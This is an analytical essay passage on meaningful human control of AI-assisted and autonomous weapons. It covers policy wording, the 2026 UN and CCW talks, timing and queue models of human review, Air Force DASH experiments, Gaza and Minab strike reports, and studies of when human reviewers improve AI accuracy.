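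In a harder case, software analyses drone video of a contested town and recommends vehicles to attack. For each vehicle, an operator sees a still image with a box around it and the word "hostile", and has ten seconds to approve the strike. If the operator does nothing, the system drops the target. A commander has chosen the area and hours of operation and has limited the software to military vehicles. At full pace, the operator handles 360 recommendations an hour.

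This arrangement does not meet Article 36's version of meaningful human control. The operator presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, as Roff and Moyes described. The commander's earlier decisions do not meet the standard either, because they concern the operation as a whole and Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks.

The answer is less definite under the American standard. The operator closely resembles the one in the American working paper and so exercises little judgement. But the directive covers commanders as well as operators, and this commander made real decisions about place, time and type of target. A reviewing official could find the commander's judgement sufficient or insufficient without contradicting the directive's wording. The British standard is easier still to satisfy, because the operator's supervision and the limits set by the commander both count as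 involvement. The ministry decides whether that involvement is appropriate to a town full of civilians.

We can test the tracking condition by changing the facts and seeing whether the outcome changes. Suppose some of the military lorries are carrying wounded soldiers to hospital under a red cross, so that attacking them would be unlawful. If the software ignores the markings and the operator cannot make them out in ten seconds, the strikes still go ahead, and the system fails to track an obviously important reason not to attack. The system might still satisfy the tracing condition if the commander knew that the software ignored such markings and used it regardless, because the commander could then be held responsible even though the system was not under control.

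On Boardman and Butcher's account, meaningful control is weak here because the operator can influence the system but cannot make an informed choice. The operator has little time, a poor grasp of the situation and almost no knowledge of why the software chose the vehicle. Effective control depends on whether the operator catches enough errors to justify the delay, and that would have to be measured. If both are weak, the approval step does little good. The force could then give the operator fewer targets and more time for each, or rely more on prior control, for example by restricting the software to a road that civilians have left.

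The UN text may not apply to the system at all. The report that the expert group adopted in September 2026 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Software that cannot fire until the operator presses a button seems to fall outside this definition, even if pressing it involves little real judgment. The answer changes if the force can switch off the approval step. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its designers intended.

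In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari thinks the description may cover more than governments intended. It covers any "combination" of weapons and other components operating together, whereas earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. In a network where one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third machine attacks, the combination can change from one strike to the next. Read literally, the description could include recommendation software merely because its output can be sent to an autonomous weapon. If so, governments that are bound to review new weapons for legality may have to review the software too.

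Whether ten seconds is enough depends partly on how much the operator has to judge in that time. Suppose analysts have watched a single vehicle for three days, a lawyer has reviewed the file, and the operator has ten seconds at the end to check that no one has walked up to the vehicle. This would satisfy most of these standards, because other people have already answered the difficult questions and the operator only has to answer a simple one. Ten seconds could also be enough on a ship in open water, where the operator only has to recognise an incoming missile. In the town, however, the operator has to do nearly all of the human work in those ten seconds.

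### The dispute over the word "appropriate"

The American and British standards could both accommodate the operator in the town, and critics think this reveals a flaw in them. UNA-UK, a British charity that promotes the work of the United Nations, objects that the British wording could mean almost anything. A ministry could count choosing a city and a time of day as involvement and declare this appropriate to the context without contradicting the phrase. Such an attack might still break the law of war, but the phrase would add no restraint beyond the law's.

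In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts (2021) argue from the history of air defence that a reduced human role has come to seem normal, and that this practice now sets an informal standard for what counts as appropriate. Armed forces automated air defence systems over decades to cope with faster threats. Each step seemed reasonable, but together they reduced many operators to watching a machine and occasionally vetoing it, often with too little time or information to do so sensibly. Their evidence includes several accidents in which these systems shot down friendly or civilian aircraft. Officials who ask whether the human role in a new weapon is appropriate will therefore compare it with a role that has already shrunk.

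This plausibly explains how a flexible word can lose its force without anyone deciding that it should, but it is less certain that the habit will spread. Crews use automatic air defences mostly against missiles and aircraft, in places where little else looks like a target. An official could accept that role at sea and reject it for strikes in a town. Decades of air defence show that practice tends to set a minimum if nobody else does, but they cannot show which way officials will go.

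"Meaningful" is less vague than "appropriate" because it excludes nominal control in every case, which is what campaigners introduced it to do. "Appropriate" sets no fixed minimum, so someone could say without contradiction that the appropriate amount of human judgement for a certain weapon is almost none. Defenders of "appropriate" can reply that "meaningful" is also poorly defined. Kwik makes this point about the long debate over the term, and Kwik's need to assemble a framework from eight years of documents lends it some support.

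A better reply is that one fixed level cannot suit every system. A rule that a person must approve every shot would protect civilians in a town, but on a ship under missile attack it could get the crew killed without protecting anyone. The critics can accept this, though. Cars and lorries have different required stopping distances, and no one thinks this means each driver should decide how good the brakes need to be. A government could let the level vary and still publish a minimum, state which conditions justify less involvement, and let someone outside the unit check compliance.

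Unlike some others who use the word, Boardman and Butcher keep a legal and moral component in their account, so they can also answer the charge that "appropriate" is a polite word for "convenient". They cannot answer the charge of elasticity, because their account still lacks a threshold and a rule for conflicts. Two honest officials could apply it to the operator in the town and disagree. Whether better results should outweigh control is a moral question, which the word "appropriate" cannot settle.

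### The wording in December 2026

The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 and kept the phrase about appropriate levels of judgement. In July 2026, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions should be updated, and observed that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that President Trump had directed the armed forces and national security agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. That order puts pressure on the officials who have to decide how much judgement is appropriate, although it does not determine the answer.

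Some members of Congress want a firmer rule than the directive provides. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep authority over lethal force with humans (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A panel's approval does not make a rule law, but if Congress enacted one, the Pentagon could no longer change it by rewriting its own directive.

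In Britain, the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" comes from the 2022 policy. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added *JSP 936*, a set of internal rules for applying its AI principles. The British government can revise its policy, and the American government its directive, without a vote in the legislature.

At the UN, the wording changed repeatedly during 2026. In January the chair moved "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains. A requirement in the second part looks new, and several governments did not want new requirements. By the last session, which began on 31 August, delegates were arguing over word order. 한겨레21 reports that the June draft required "human judgement and control", and that others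 wanted "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan were among those who objected to the change, because "human" would then describe only the judgement, and readers could think a machine exercised the control. Greece also preferred the original order, but according to a United Nations transcript, its delegate accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control.

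The text still referred to "control and human judgment" in the final hours before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated before the adoption that these references created no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also took the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised earlier. A government that holds this view can support the text and keep using any weapon it already considers lawful.

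Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the group's report, dated 4 September, for affirming that human control and judgement are needed to comply with international law. But the organisation complains that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. They had references to ethical considerations removed, along with references to design and development and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

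These cuts affect the substance of control more than the word order does. Two of Boardman and Butcher's six dimensions are understanding the system and being able to predict its behaviour, and an operator can hardly have either if nobody has to make the weapon explainable or predictable. According to 한겨레21, Russia, India and Israel told the meeting that terms such as "explainability" were unclear, and Türkiye said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn. The terms were still dropped, although Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability and a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions. Traceability, for example, would mean that people can record and reconstruct a weapon's inputs and actions.

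Some of the deleted provisions would have directly limited prior control. The June draft barred the use of a weapon whose effects its users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. Israel objected that the law requires a reasonable assessment based on the information available before an attack, and does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of using it. The United States thought the provision duplicated another one. Austria was baffled, since the provision had long been in the draft without complaint. The June draft also limited how many engagements a weapon could carry out by itself, and required a person's approval before a weapon in operation could substantially change its targets or mission. Without the approval requirement, a commander's limits might no longer match what the weapon is doing when it attacks.

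Supporters of stronger rules got some of what they wanted in the compromise. The ICRC (2026) had told governments in August that the draft's description of autonomous weapons must not be weakened or narrowed, and the chair reported that the group rejected proposals to restrict it to weapons designed mainly for autonomous attack. When the chair presented a revised draft on 3 September, delegates from Switzerland and Brazil called it a possible "landing zone", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. But Switzerland warned against diluting it further, and France reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty.

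Governments had a chance to start work on a treaty at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. By then 76 states supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were among the convention's 128 parties. But the convention works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened over the last two days. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. both had been removed, after Russia reportedly objected to them.

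The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status are unsettled. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and Løvold both attribute this result to Russian and American opposition. Any one party can still block a binding text within the convention, and Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The existing law of war still binds everyone, but each government decides how much human involvement a particular weapon needs beyond what that law requires.

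## Whether human involvement makes decisions too slow

Boardman and Butcher list delay first among the drawbacks of too much human involvement. Delay can mean that a single decision takes too long or that too few decisions are made in a given time. If a headquarters has fifty lawyers who each spend an hour reviewing a target, it can handle fifty targets an hour, but nobody can attack a target until its hour of review is over. Hiring fifty more lawyers would double the number of targets handled per hour, but each review would still take an hour.

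### A time budget for one missile

Suppose a ship's radar detects an incoming missile 30 km away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, arrives in 100 seconds. One flying at 900 metres per second arrives in 33. If the ship's systems need 25 seconds to track and intercept the missile, a person has 75 seconds to decide whether to intercept the slower one and about 8 seconds for the faster one. In general, the time left for a person to decide is the detection range divided by the missile's speed, minus the time the systems need.

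In 75 seconds an officer can look at the flight path, check whether the contact is sending an airliner's identification signal, and ask a colleague, but in 8 seconds the officer can do little more than react to the alert. These figures also overstate the time available, because they run until the missile reaches the ship. If the crew reserves 10 seconds for a second shot, it still has 65 seconds for the slower missile but none for the faster one.

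Whether the ship can respond in time depends on detection range and the machines' speed as well as the officer's. To give the officer 20 seconds against the faster missile, the navy could detect it at 40.5 km instead of 30, or cut the machines' share from 25 seconds to about 13. Both cost money, and the horizon limits detection range, since a missile that skims the waves stays below it until fairly close to the ship. Still, part of what looks like human slowness here is due to short radar range.

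### A queue of cases

Analysts who review possible targets are usually under time pressure because new cases keep arriving, rather than because a missile is approaching. The simplest model of this assumes that cases arrive randomly and independently at a constant average rate, and that one reviewer takes them in order. It also assumes that review times vary randomly around an average, following an exponential distribution. The average time in hours from a case's arrival to the end of its review is then 1 divided by the number of cases the reviewer can clear per hour minus the number that arrive per hour.

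A reviewer who can clear 120 cases an hour spends 30 seconds on each. If cases arrive at random at an average of 100 an hour, the reviewer has spare capacity for 20 more, so the average case takes a twentieth of an hour, or 3 minutes, including the wait. At 115 an hour, the spare capacity falls to 5 and the average case takes 12 minutes. A 15 percent rise in arrivals has quadrupled the delay, even though the reviewer works as fast as before. This happens because random arrivals come in bunches, and a reviewer with little spare capacity takes a long time to clear each bunch. At 119 an hour the average delay is an hour, and at 120 or more the backlog never stabilizes.

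Adding a second reviewer of the same speed cuts the delay from 12 minutes to about 39 seconds, only slightly longer than the review itself. Looking at each case less carefully also shortens the queue. If the single reviewer cuts the average review from 30 seconds to 20, the delay falls from 12 minutes to less than one. An officer who monitors only the length of the queue will see the improvement but not what the reviewer has stopped checking. Real queues differ from the model because targets arrive in waves and staff move urgent ones to the front, but a nearly full workload has much the same effect.

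### The person's share of the whole process

Removing a person from a decision saves at most the time that person takes. If a strike takes 20 minutes from detection to launch and a commander's approval accounts for 2 of them, removing the approval cuts the total to 18 minutes. Removing it may save no time if the commander decides while something else is happening anyway, such as an aircraft flying to the area.

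If AI cuts the other steps from 18 minutes to 1, the commander's 2-minute approval takes up two thirds of the process, and removing it would make the process three times as fast. The commander takes no longer than before, but approval is now the slowest step, so a force that automates the rest of its targeting should expect growing pressure to automate approval as well.

### Planning with and without AI

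In 2025, the U.S. Air Force compared planning with and without AI in a series of Las Vegas experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Programmers from industry and the Air Force built software for battle managers, the officers who assign aircraft and other forces to tasks during a fight, and the officers tried it in simulated combat.

In DASH 1, an Air Force experiment, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario in the usual way and then a similar one with AI. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that, in the Air Force's initial results, staff with AI made decisions seven times as fast, dealt with twice as many operational problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. An Air Force colonel said the machines' errors were "on par with human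 error". But the staff had already practised on a similar scenario before they used the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The second scenario may also have been easier. Having half the staff start with the AI would have reduced the effect of practice, and swapping the scenarios between groups would have reduced the effect of any difference in difficulty.

In DASH 2, seven teams spent two weeks building tools to choose the best available weapon for a given target. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI produced ten in roughly 8 seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference at 400-fold in plans per minute. But he also said that not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that did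 not suit the weather, and he expected that people would need to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

The Air Force's own account is more favorable. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, 70 percent of its recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. The two accounts are compatible if the human plans had many errors too, which seems likely given the next experiment.

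DASH 3 required more complicated plans, such as an attack by a bomber that could approach from several directions and needed refuelling and protection on each route. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI systems could generate plans in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable. Breaking Defense (2026) called this a stark contrast to earlier Air Force tests in which planning software had made subtle errors.

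The comparison somewhat favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so the organisers had to add it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Weather was the general's example of what the software got wrong in DASH 2, so DASH 3 may have been an easier test in this respect. One officer who took part described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from but not to use as they were.

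Even with these reservations, the difference between 19 minutes and less than one is too large for the test's design to explain. Software can draft many kinds of plan far faster than people can. The experiments do not show that human *approval* is slow, because they compared people working without AI with either people using it or the software's own output. None of the published results compare the same software with and without a person checking its plans.

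By a rough calculation, checking AI plans would add little delay if the commander needs only one usable plan. Suppose an officer spends two minutes on each plan and stops at the first that works. If 70 percent of plans are viable, this takes an average of about 1.4 checks, or just under three minutes. If 97 percent are viable, it takes slightly over two minutes. Either way, the force has a checked plan much sooner than if people had written one from scratch. This assumes the officer can recognise a bad plan in two minutes, which is harder when the errors are subtle.

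Checking every solution would take much longer. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent two minutes on each would need ten hours to review the solutions to a single problem. Someone or something therefore has to select the few plans an officer will see, and if the software does this, it also limits the officer's choice.

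AI planning is not always quick. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), which covers ground combat, found the computation fast enough for decision makers only in certain scenarios. For the others, it suggests showing each result as the software finds it. The Air Force has started to put less emphasis on speed. Henley's account of a later DASH experiment, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no planning times. It quotes the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as wanting more than faster reactions, and describes new problems in which officers had to weigh trade-offs with no perfect answer.

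### Review times in Gaza

The best-known claims about rushed review in a real war concern Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) draws on investigations from 2023 and 2024 by the magazines +972 and Local Call. These rely heavily on anonymous sources, so the claims here are allegations. According to the reports, software including a system called Gospel raised the number of potential targets produced from 50 a year to 100 a day, and staff reviewed and approved or rejected them. One source compared the work to a factory and complained of having no time to examine targets in depth. Superiors allegedly judged staff by how many targets they generated.

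Another source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Lavender also reportedly had an error rate of about 10 percent. The Israeli military disputed this account in 2024, denying that it used AI to identify militants and describing the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

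If the source is right, the content of the check was as serious a problem as its length. Confirming that a target is a man can reveal that the software has picked a woman by mistake, but not that it has picked the wrong man. Spending 20 minutes on this check instead of 20 seconds would not help a reviewer determine whether the man was a fighter. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice breached the duty to take precautions in attack. Their legal argument is strong if the reports are accurate, but it is not further evidence for them.

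Reviewing a hundred targets a day also need not be rushed. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 50 hours, which seven analysts could cover in one eight-hour shift each. The queue of people marked by Lavender may have been much longer, but someone still had to decide how many reviewers to assign and how fast to attack. Amoroso and colleagues call a shortage of time that commanders create through such decisions "induced", and one that a missile in flight imposes "inherent".

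### Pace and review in the 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States used AI on a large scale when it and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior American officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, which Palantir builds, combines data from many sources and lets staff plan strikes in a single program. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, it reduces hours or days of work to minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited by Air Force Times.

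Accounts differ on the role of Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic and built into Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Air Force Times reports that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The time people spent reviewing each target is not public. Without it, the total number of strikes is weak evidence of the quality of the review, because a force can hit a thousand targets in a day after months of careful preparation or after a single hurried night.

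On that first day, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that 157 people died, 123 of them children. The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been part of the base.

The public findings so far come from the UN mission, which reported in September 2026 that it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The investigators also thought American forces had acted recklessly, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). A State Department official dismissed the report as not credible.

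The Pentagon had not published its own investigation by late October, so its conclusions are known only from officials and other sources who spoke to journalists. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI.

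Later reports gave AI a larger role. In September, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, listed over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old images among the causes Pentagon investigators had found for the strike on an Iranian primary school. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

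A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), reported that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff had trusted these recommendations too much. They did not claim that the software ordered the strike or carried it out. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said that a person made the final decision, but this was his own assessment and not a finding.

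The earlier and later reports can both be right. The mistake began in a human-made record, the software passed it on, and people trusted the software to make a check that it apparently didn't make. We still don't know how much difference the software made, because staff working from the same database without Maven might also have attacked the school.

It is also uncertain whether haste was to blame. The record had been wrong for years, and a slower campaign using it could have led to the same strike. Having ten minutes instead of ten seconds would not have helped the last officer in the chain if that officer saw only the old label. Semafor makes a similar point about image analysts, who would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent pictures with older ones.

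Other reports suggest that people did give up checks that might have caught the error. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that there had been repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that bypassing them contributed directly to the strike. Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked this partly to staff cuts. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically scaled back the Pentagon office meant to prevent such accidents. If these accounts are correct, human involvement was missing at stages before the final approval.

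A check at that earlier stage would have slowed the campaign very little. A school building doesn't move, so staff could have compared the images days before the war. Even half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work. American doctrine gives 72 hours as the lower end of normal planning for deliberate targets, and finishing in that time would require about seven people working at any one time, or 21 in three shifts. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument is hard to answer for a fixed target, because feasibility then depends much more on staffing than on the enemy's speed.

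### Tempo as a choice

Gaza and Minab support the objection that armed forces partly choose the tempo that leaves people too little time. A commander can usually attack fifty fixed targets tomorrow instead of a hundred today. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* quotes Hegseth's instruction, borrowed from Elon Musk, to "accelerate like hell", and argues that speed is taking priority over judgement. NATO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, which summarises a research symposium with 180 participants, similarly warns that human factors could "again" become the first victim of speed.

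Setting the tempo also involves deciding how to use the time that AI saves. If software drafts a plan in one minute instead of 19, a headquarters can make many more plans, or it can spend ten minutes checking one and still finish eight minutes early. A Canadian officer in DASH 3 hoped for something like the second use, with AI freeing people to concentrate on the human side of war. The sources in Gaza instead described staff under pressure to approve targets as fast as the software produced them.

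The argument for a faster tempo has some force, but only for decisions that a faster enemy can make obsolete. A side that gathers information, decides and gives orders more quickly can act again before its opponent has responded to the first move. No single commander chooses this competition, and one who slows down alone may lose. But while a decision to strike a mobile launcher must be made before it drives away, there is generally no such deadline for a barracks, or for a building that the records wrongly list as one.

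Faster decisions do not necessarily bring better results. A plan ready at midnight is no more useful than one ready at 5 a.m. if the aircraft leave at 6 a.m. The number of approved targets can also be a misleading measure, because a hundred attacks on unimportant buildings may do less to win a war than one attack on the right bridge. The DASH experiments measured how quickly software produced plans and whether the plans were viable, but a viable plan can still serve a poor strategy.

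Human verification may use up some of the time that AI saves. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and some people hope that AI will detect launches sooner and so give leaders longer to decide. Amoroso and colleagues argue that staff would have to verify the AI's warning first, because one false alarm could start a nuclear war. If the software saved three minutes and verification took five, leaders would have two minutes less. But only the extra verification time should count, since a responsible staff would also check a warning from an older system. If that check took four minutes, the AI would add only one minute of verification, and leaders would still gain two minutes.

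Delay can also stop a crisis from getting worse. The Lowy Institute article retells a thought experiment about the 1962 Cuban missile crisis by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. In it, the American ships blockading Cuba carry autonomous weapons that fire at any Soviet ship that crosses the line. These weapons might deter the Soviets better than a human crew, because the decision to start a fight would rest with the Soviets. But the Soviets might not believe that the weapons were really autonomous, and a malfunction could start the fight anyway. A human captain could hold fire for an hour while the two governments talked. The hour would help only if they used it to talk, and it could be dangerous if one of them used it to prepare an attack, so the example does not show that slower decisions are generally safer. It does show that a force can lose something by removing a pause, even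 if its measured reaction time improves.

### When the attacker sets the clock

The argument that tempo is a choice is weakest in air and missile defence, because a ship's captain does not choose when the enemy fires or how fast the missile flies. Once the faster missile in the earlier example appears on the radar, the crew has 8 seconds. The navy chose to send the ship there and could have bought a better radar, but the crew cannot change those decisions during an attack. If the rules required an officer to understand and approve each shot, the officer would have to approve without understanding or let the missile through. The people who set the gun's limits beforehand would therefore have to make most of the judgements.

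This reply justifies less automation than its supporters sometimes want. It covers a shot at the incoming missile but not necessarily a later shot at the launcher, which may stay in place long enough for someone to examine it properly. It also applies only to fast missiles. Against the slower missile, the officer has 75 seconds, which is enough for a real decision, so a navy that automated that shot would need a different reason.

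Even slow missiles leave little time for approval when many arrive at once. If ten arrive together and one officer must approve every shot, the 75 seconds must be divided among them, leaving 7.5 seconds for each. A second officer would double that to 15 seconds, but would not extend the 8 seconds available for a single fast missile.

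## Whether human involvement makes decisions less accurate

Boardman and Butcher warned that human involvement can introduce bias and error as well as delay. Someone could therefore object to human review even when there is enough time for it, on the grounds that people's corrections do more harm than good. Whether they do depends on how accurate the machine is and how well the reviewer can tell its mistakes from its correct answers.

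### When a reviewer helps

Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is military, and a person reviews every answer. The software is right with probability *a*. The person catches a share *c* of its wrong answers and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its right ones. With only two possible answers, overturning a wrong one always produces the right one. So review adds (1 − a)c to the share of right answers and removes af from it:

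accuracy after review = a + (1 − a)c − af

Review helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than af, which is the same as saying that a is below c/(c + f).

A reviewer who corrects half of the software's errors (c = 0.5) and overrides one right answer in twenty (f = 0.05) lowers accuracy once the software is right more than about 91 percent of the time (0.5/0.55). If the software is right 80 percent of the time, this reviewer raises accuracy to 86 percent. If it is right 95 percent of the time, the same reviewer, though no more careless, lowers accuracy to 92.75 percent. Out of 1,000 answers, the better software gets only 50 wrong, and the reviewer corrects 25 of those while overturning 47 or 48 of the 950 right ones.

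In other words, a reviewer improves accuracy only if more than half of their overrides are right. This becomes very hard as software improves. If the software is right 99 percent of the time, c must be more than 99 times as large as f, so a reviewer who catches half of the errors must overturn fewer than about one in 200 right answers.

The formula counts every mistake equally, which a commander often should not do. If the software recommends strikes and the reviewer can only veto them, vetoing a correct recommendation spares an enemy vehicle, while vetoing a wrong one may save a family. If hitting a civilian vehicle counts as ten times as bad as sparing a military one, the limit for the same reviewer rises from 91 to 99 percent. The review is then worth having even with the 95 percent software, although it increases the total number of mistakes. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and somebody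 has to choose the weight. In missile defence the weights could favour firing, because a wrongly vetoed shot may mean the ship is lost.

### Reviewers whose catches and overrides we can count

Medicine has produced usable figures for c and f. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive a more general version of the condition above and apply it to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the software's answer and then made a final decision. We can work out c and f from their counts. Four of the studies give these results:

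| Task | Software alone | Errors caught (c) | Right answers overridden (f) | Limit, c/(c + f) | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 80% | 66% | 20% | 77% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 70% | 29% | 17% | 62% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 86% | 11% | 89% | 88% |
| Bowel videos | 73% | 42% | 5% | 88% | 80% |

The radiologists who read the knee scans caught two thirds of the software's errors, but they made the results worse because they also rejected a fifth of its right answers. The specialists who watched the bowel videos caught a much smaller share of the errors but rarely overturned a right answer, and they improved the results by about seven percentage points.

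In three of the seven studies, the final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians or the software alone. Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which people become reluctant to correct a strong machine. The knee-scan failure seems to have a different cause, since by their own counts the doctors corrected the machine often and failed mainly by sticking to their own wrong answers. A review can fail through too much deference or too little, and training staff to be more sceptical of software may raise f along with c.

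### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

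People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64), but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combining them produced a gain over both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and a loss when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One experiment they discuss shows how this can happen with equally accurate software. The AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. In the formula, skill at the task increases c and reduces f,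 so the limit rises even though a stays the same.

All of this predates most experiments with generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update covering 420 papers on such systems, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), and the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 results bear on the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers themselves checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two reviews reached the same result from almost entirely separate sets of studies.

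These averages support the premise. In over 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, the arrangement many governments describe when they promise human control. The losses were also concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), and approving or rejecting a target is such a task.

The result may not apply to war, for two reasons. The participants were mostly students, online workers and doctors, and the figures may differ for trained targeting staff. More importantly, the researchers knew the right answers and could see afterwards whether the person or the AI was better, whereas a commander has to decide beforehand. Choosing the AI because it was better on average requires a good estimate of its accuracy in the conditions of the coming fight.

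The 2026 update also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but it describes this as only a correlation. In air defence, for example, software might measure a contact's speed and height while an officer finds out whether an airliner is due. The officer then contributes information that the software lacks, instead of giving a second opinion on the same data.

### Why the numbers change in use

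The value of c may fall as the software improves. A reviewer who finds an error in one case in a thousand has less reason to look closely than one who finds an error in every fifth case. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The errors that remain in good software may also be harder for people to spot. And if the reviewer relies on the same outdated record as the software, as reportedly happened before the strike on the school in Minab, c is close to zero however long the review lasts.

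Suppose an upgrade raises the software's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent, while the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects falls from 50 to 20 percent. The reviewer still wrongly overturns 5 percent of the software's correct outputs. Review raised accuracy from 80 to 86 percent before the upgrade, but lowers it from 90 to 87.5 percent afterwards. The 10-point improvement in the software therefore makes the final decisions only 1.5 points more accurate.

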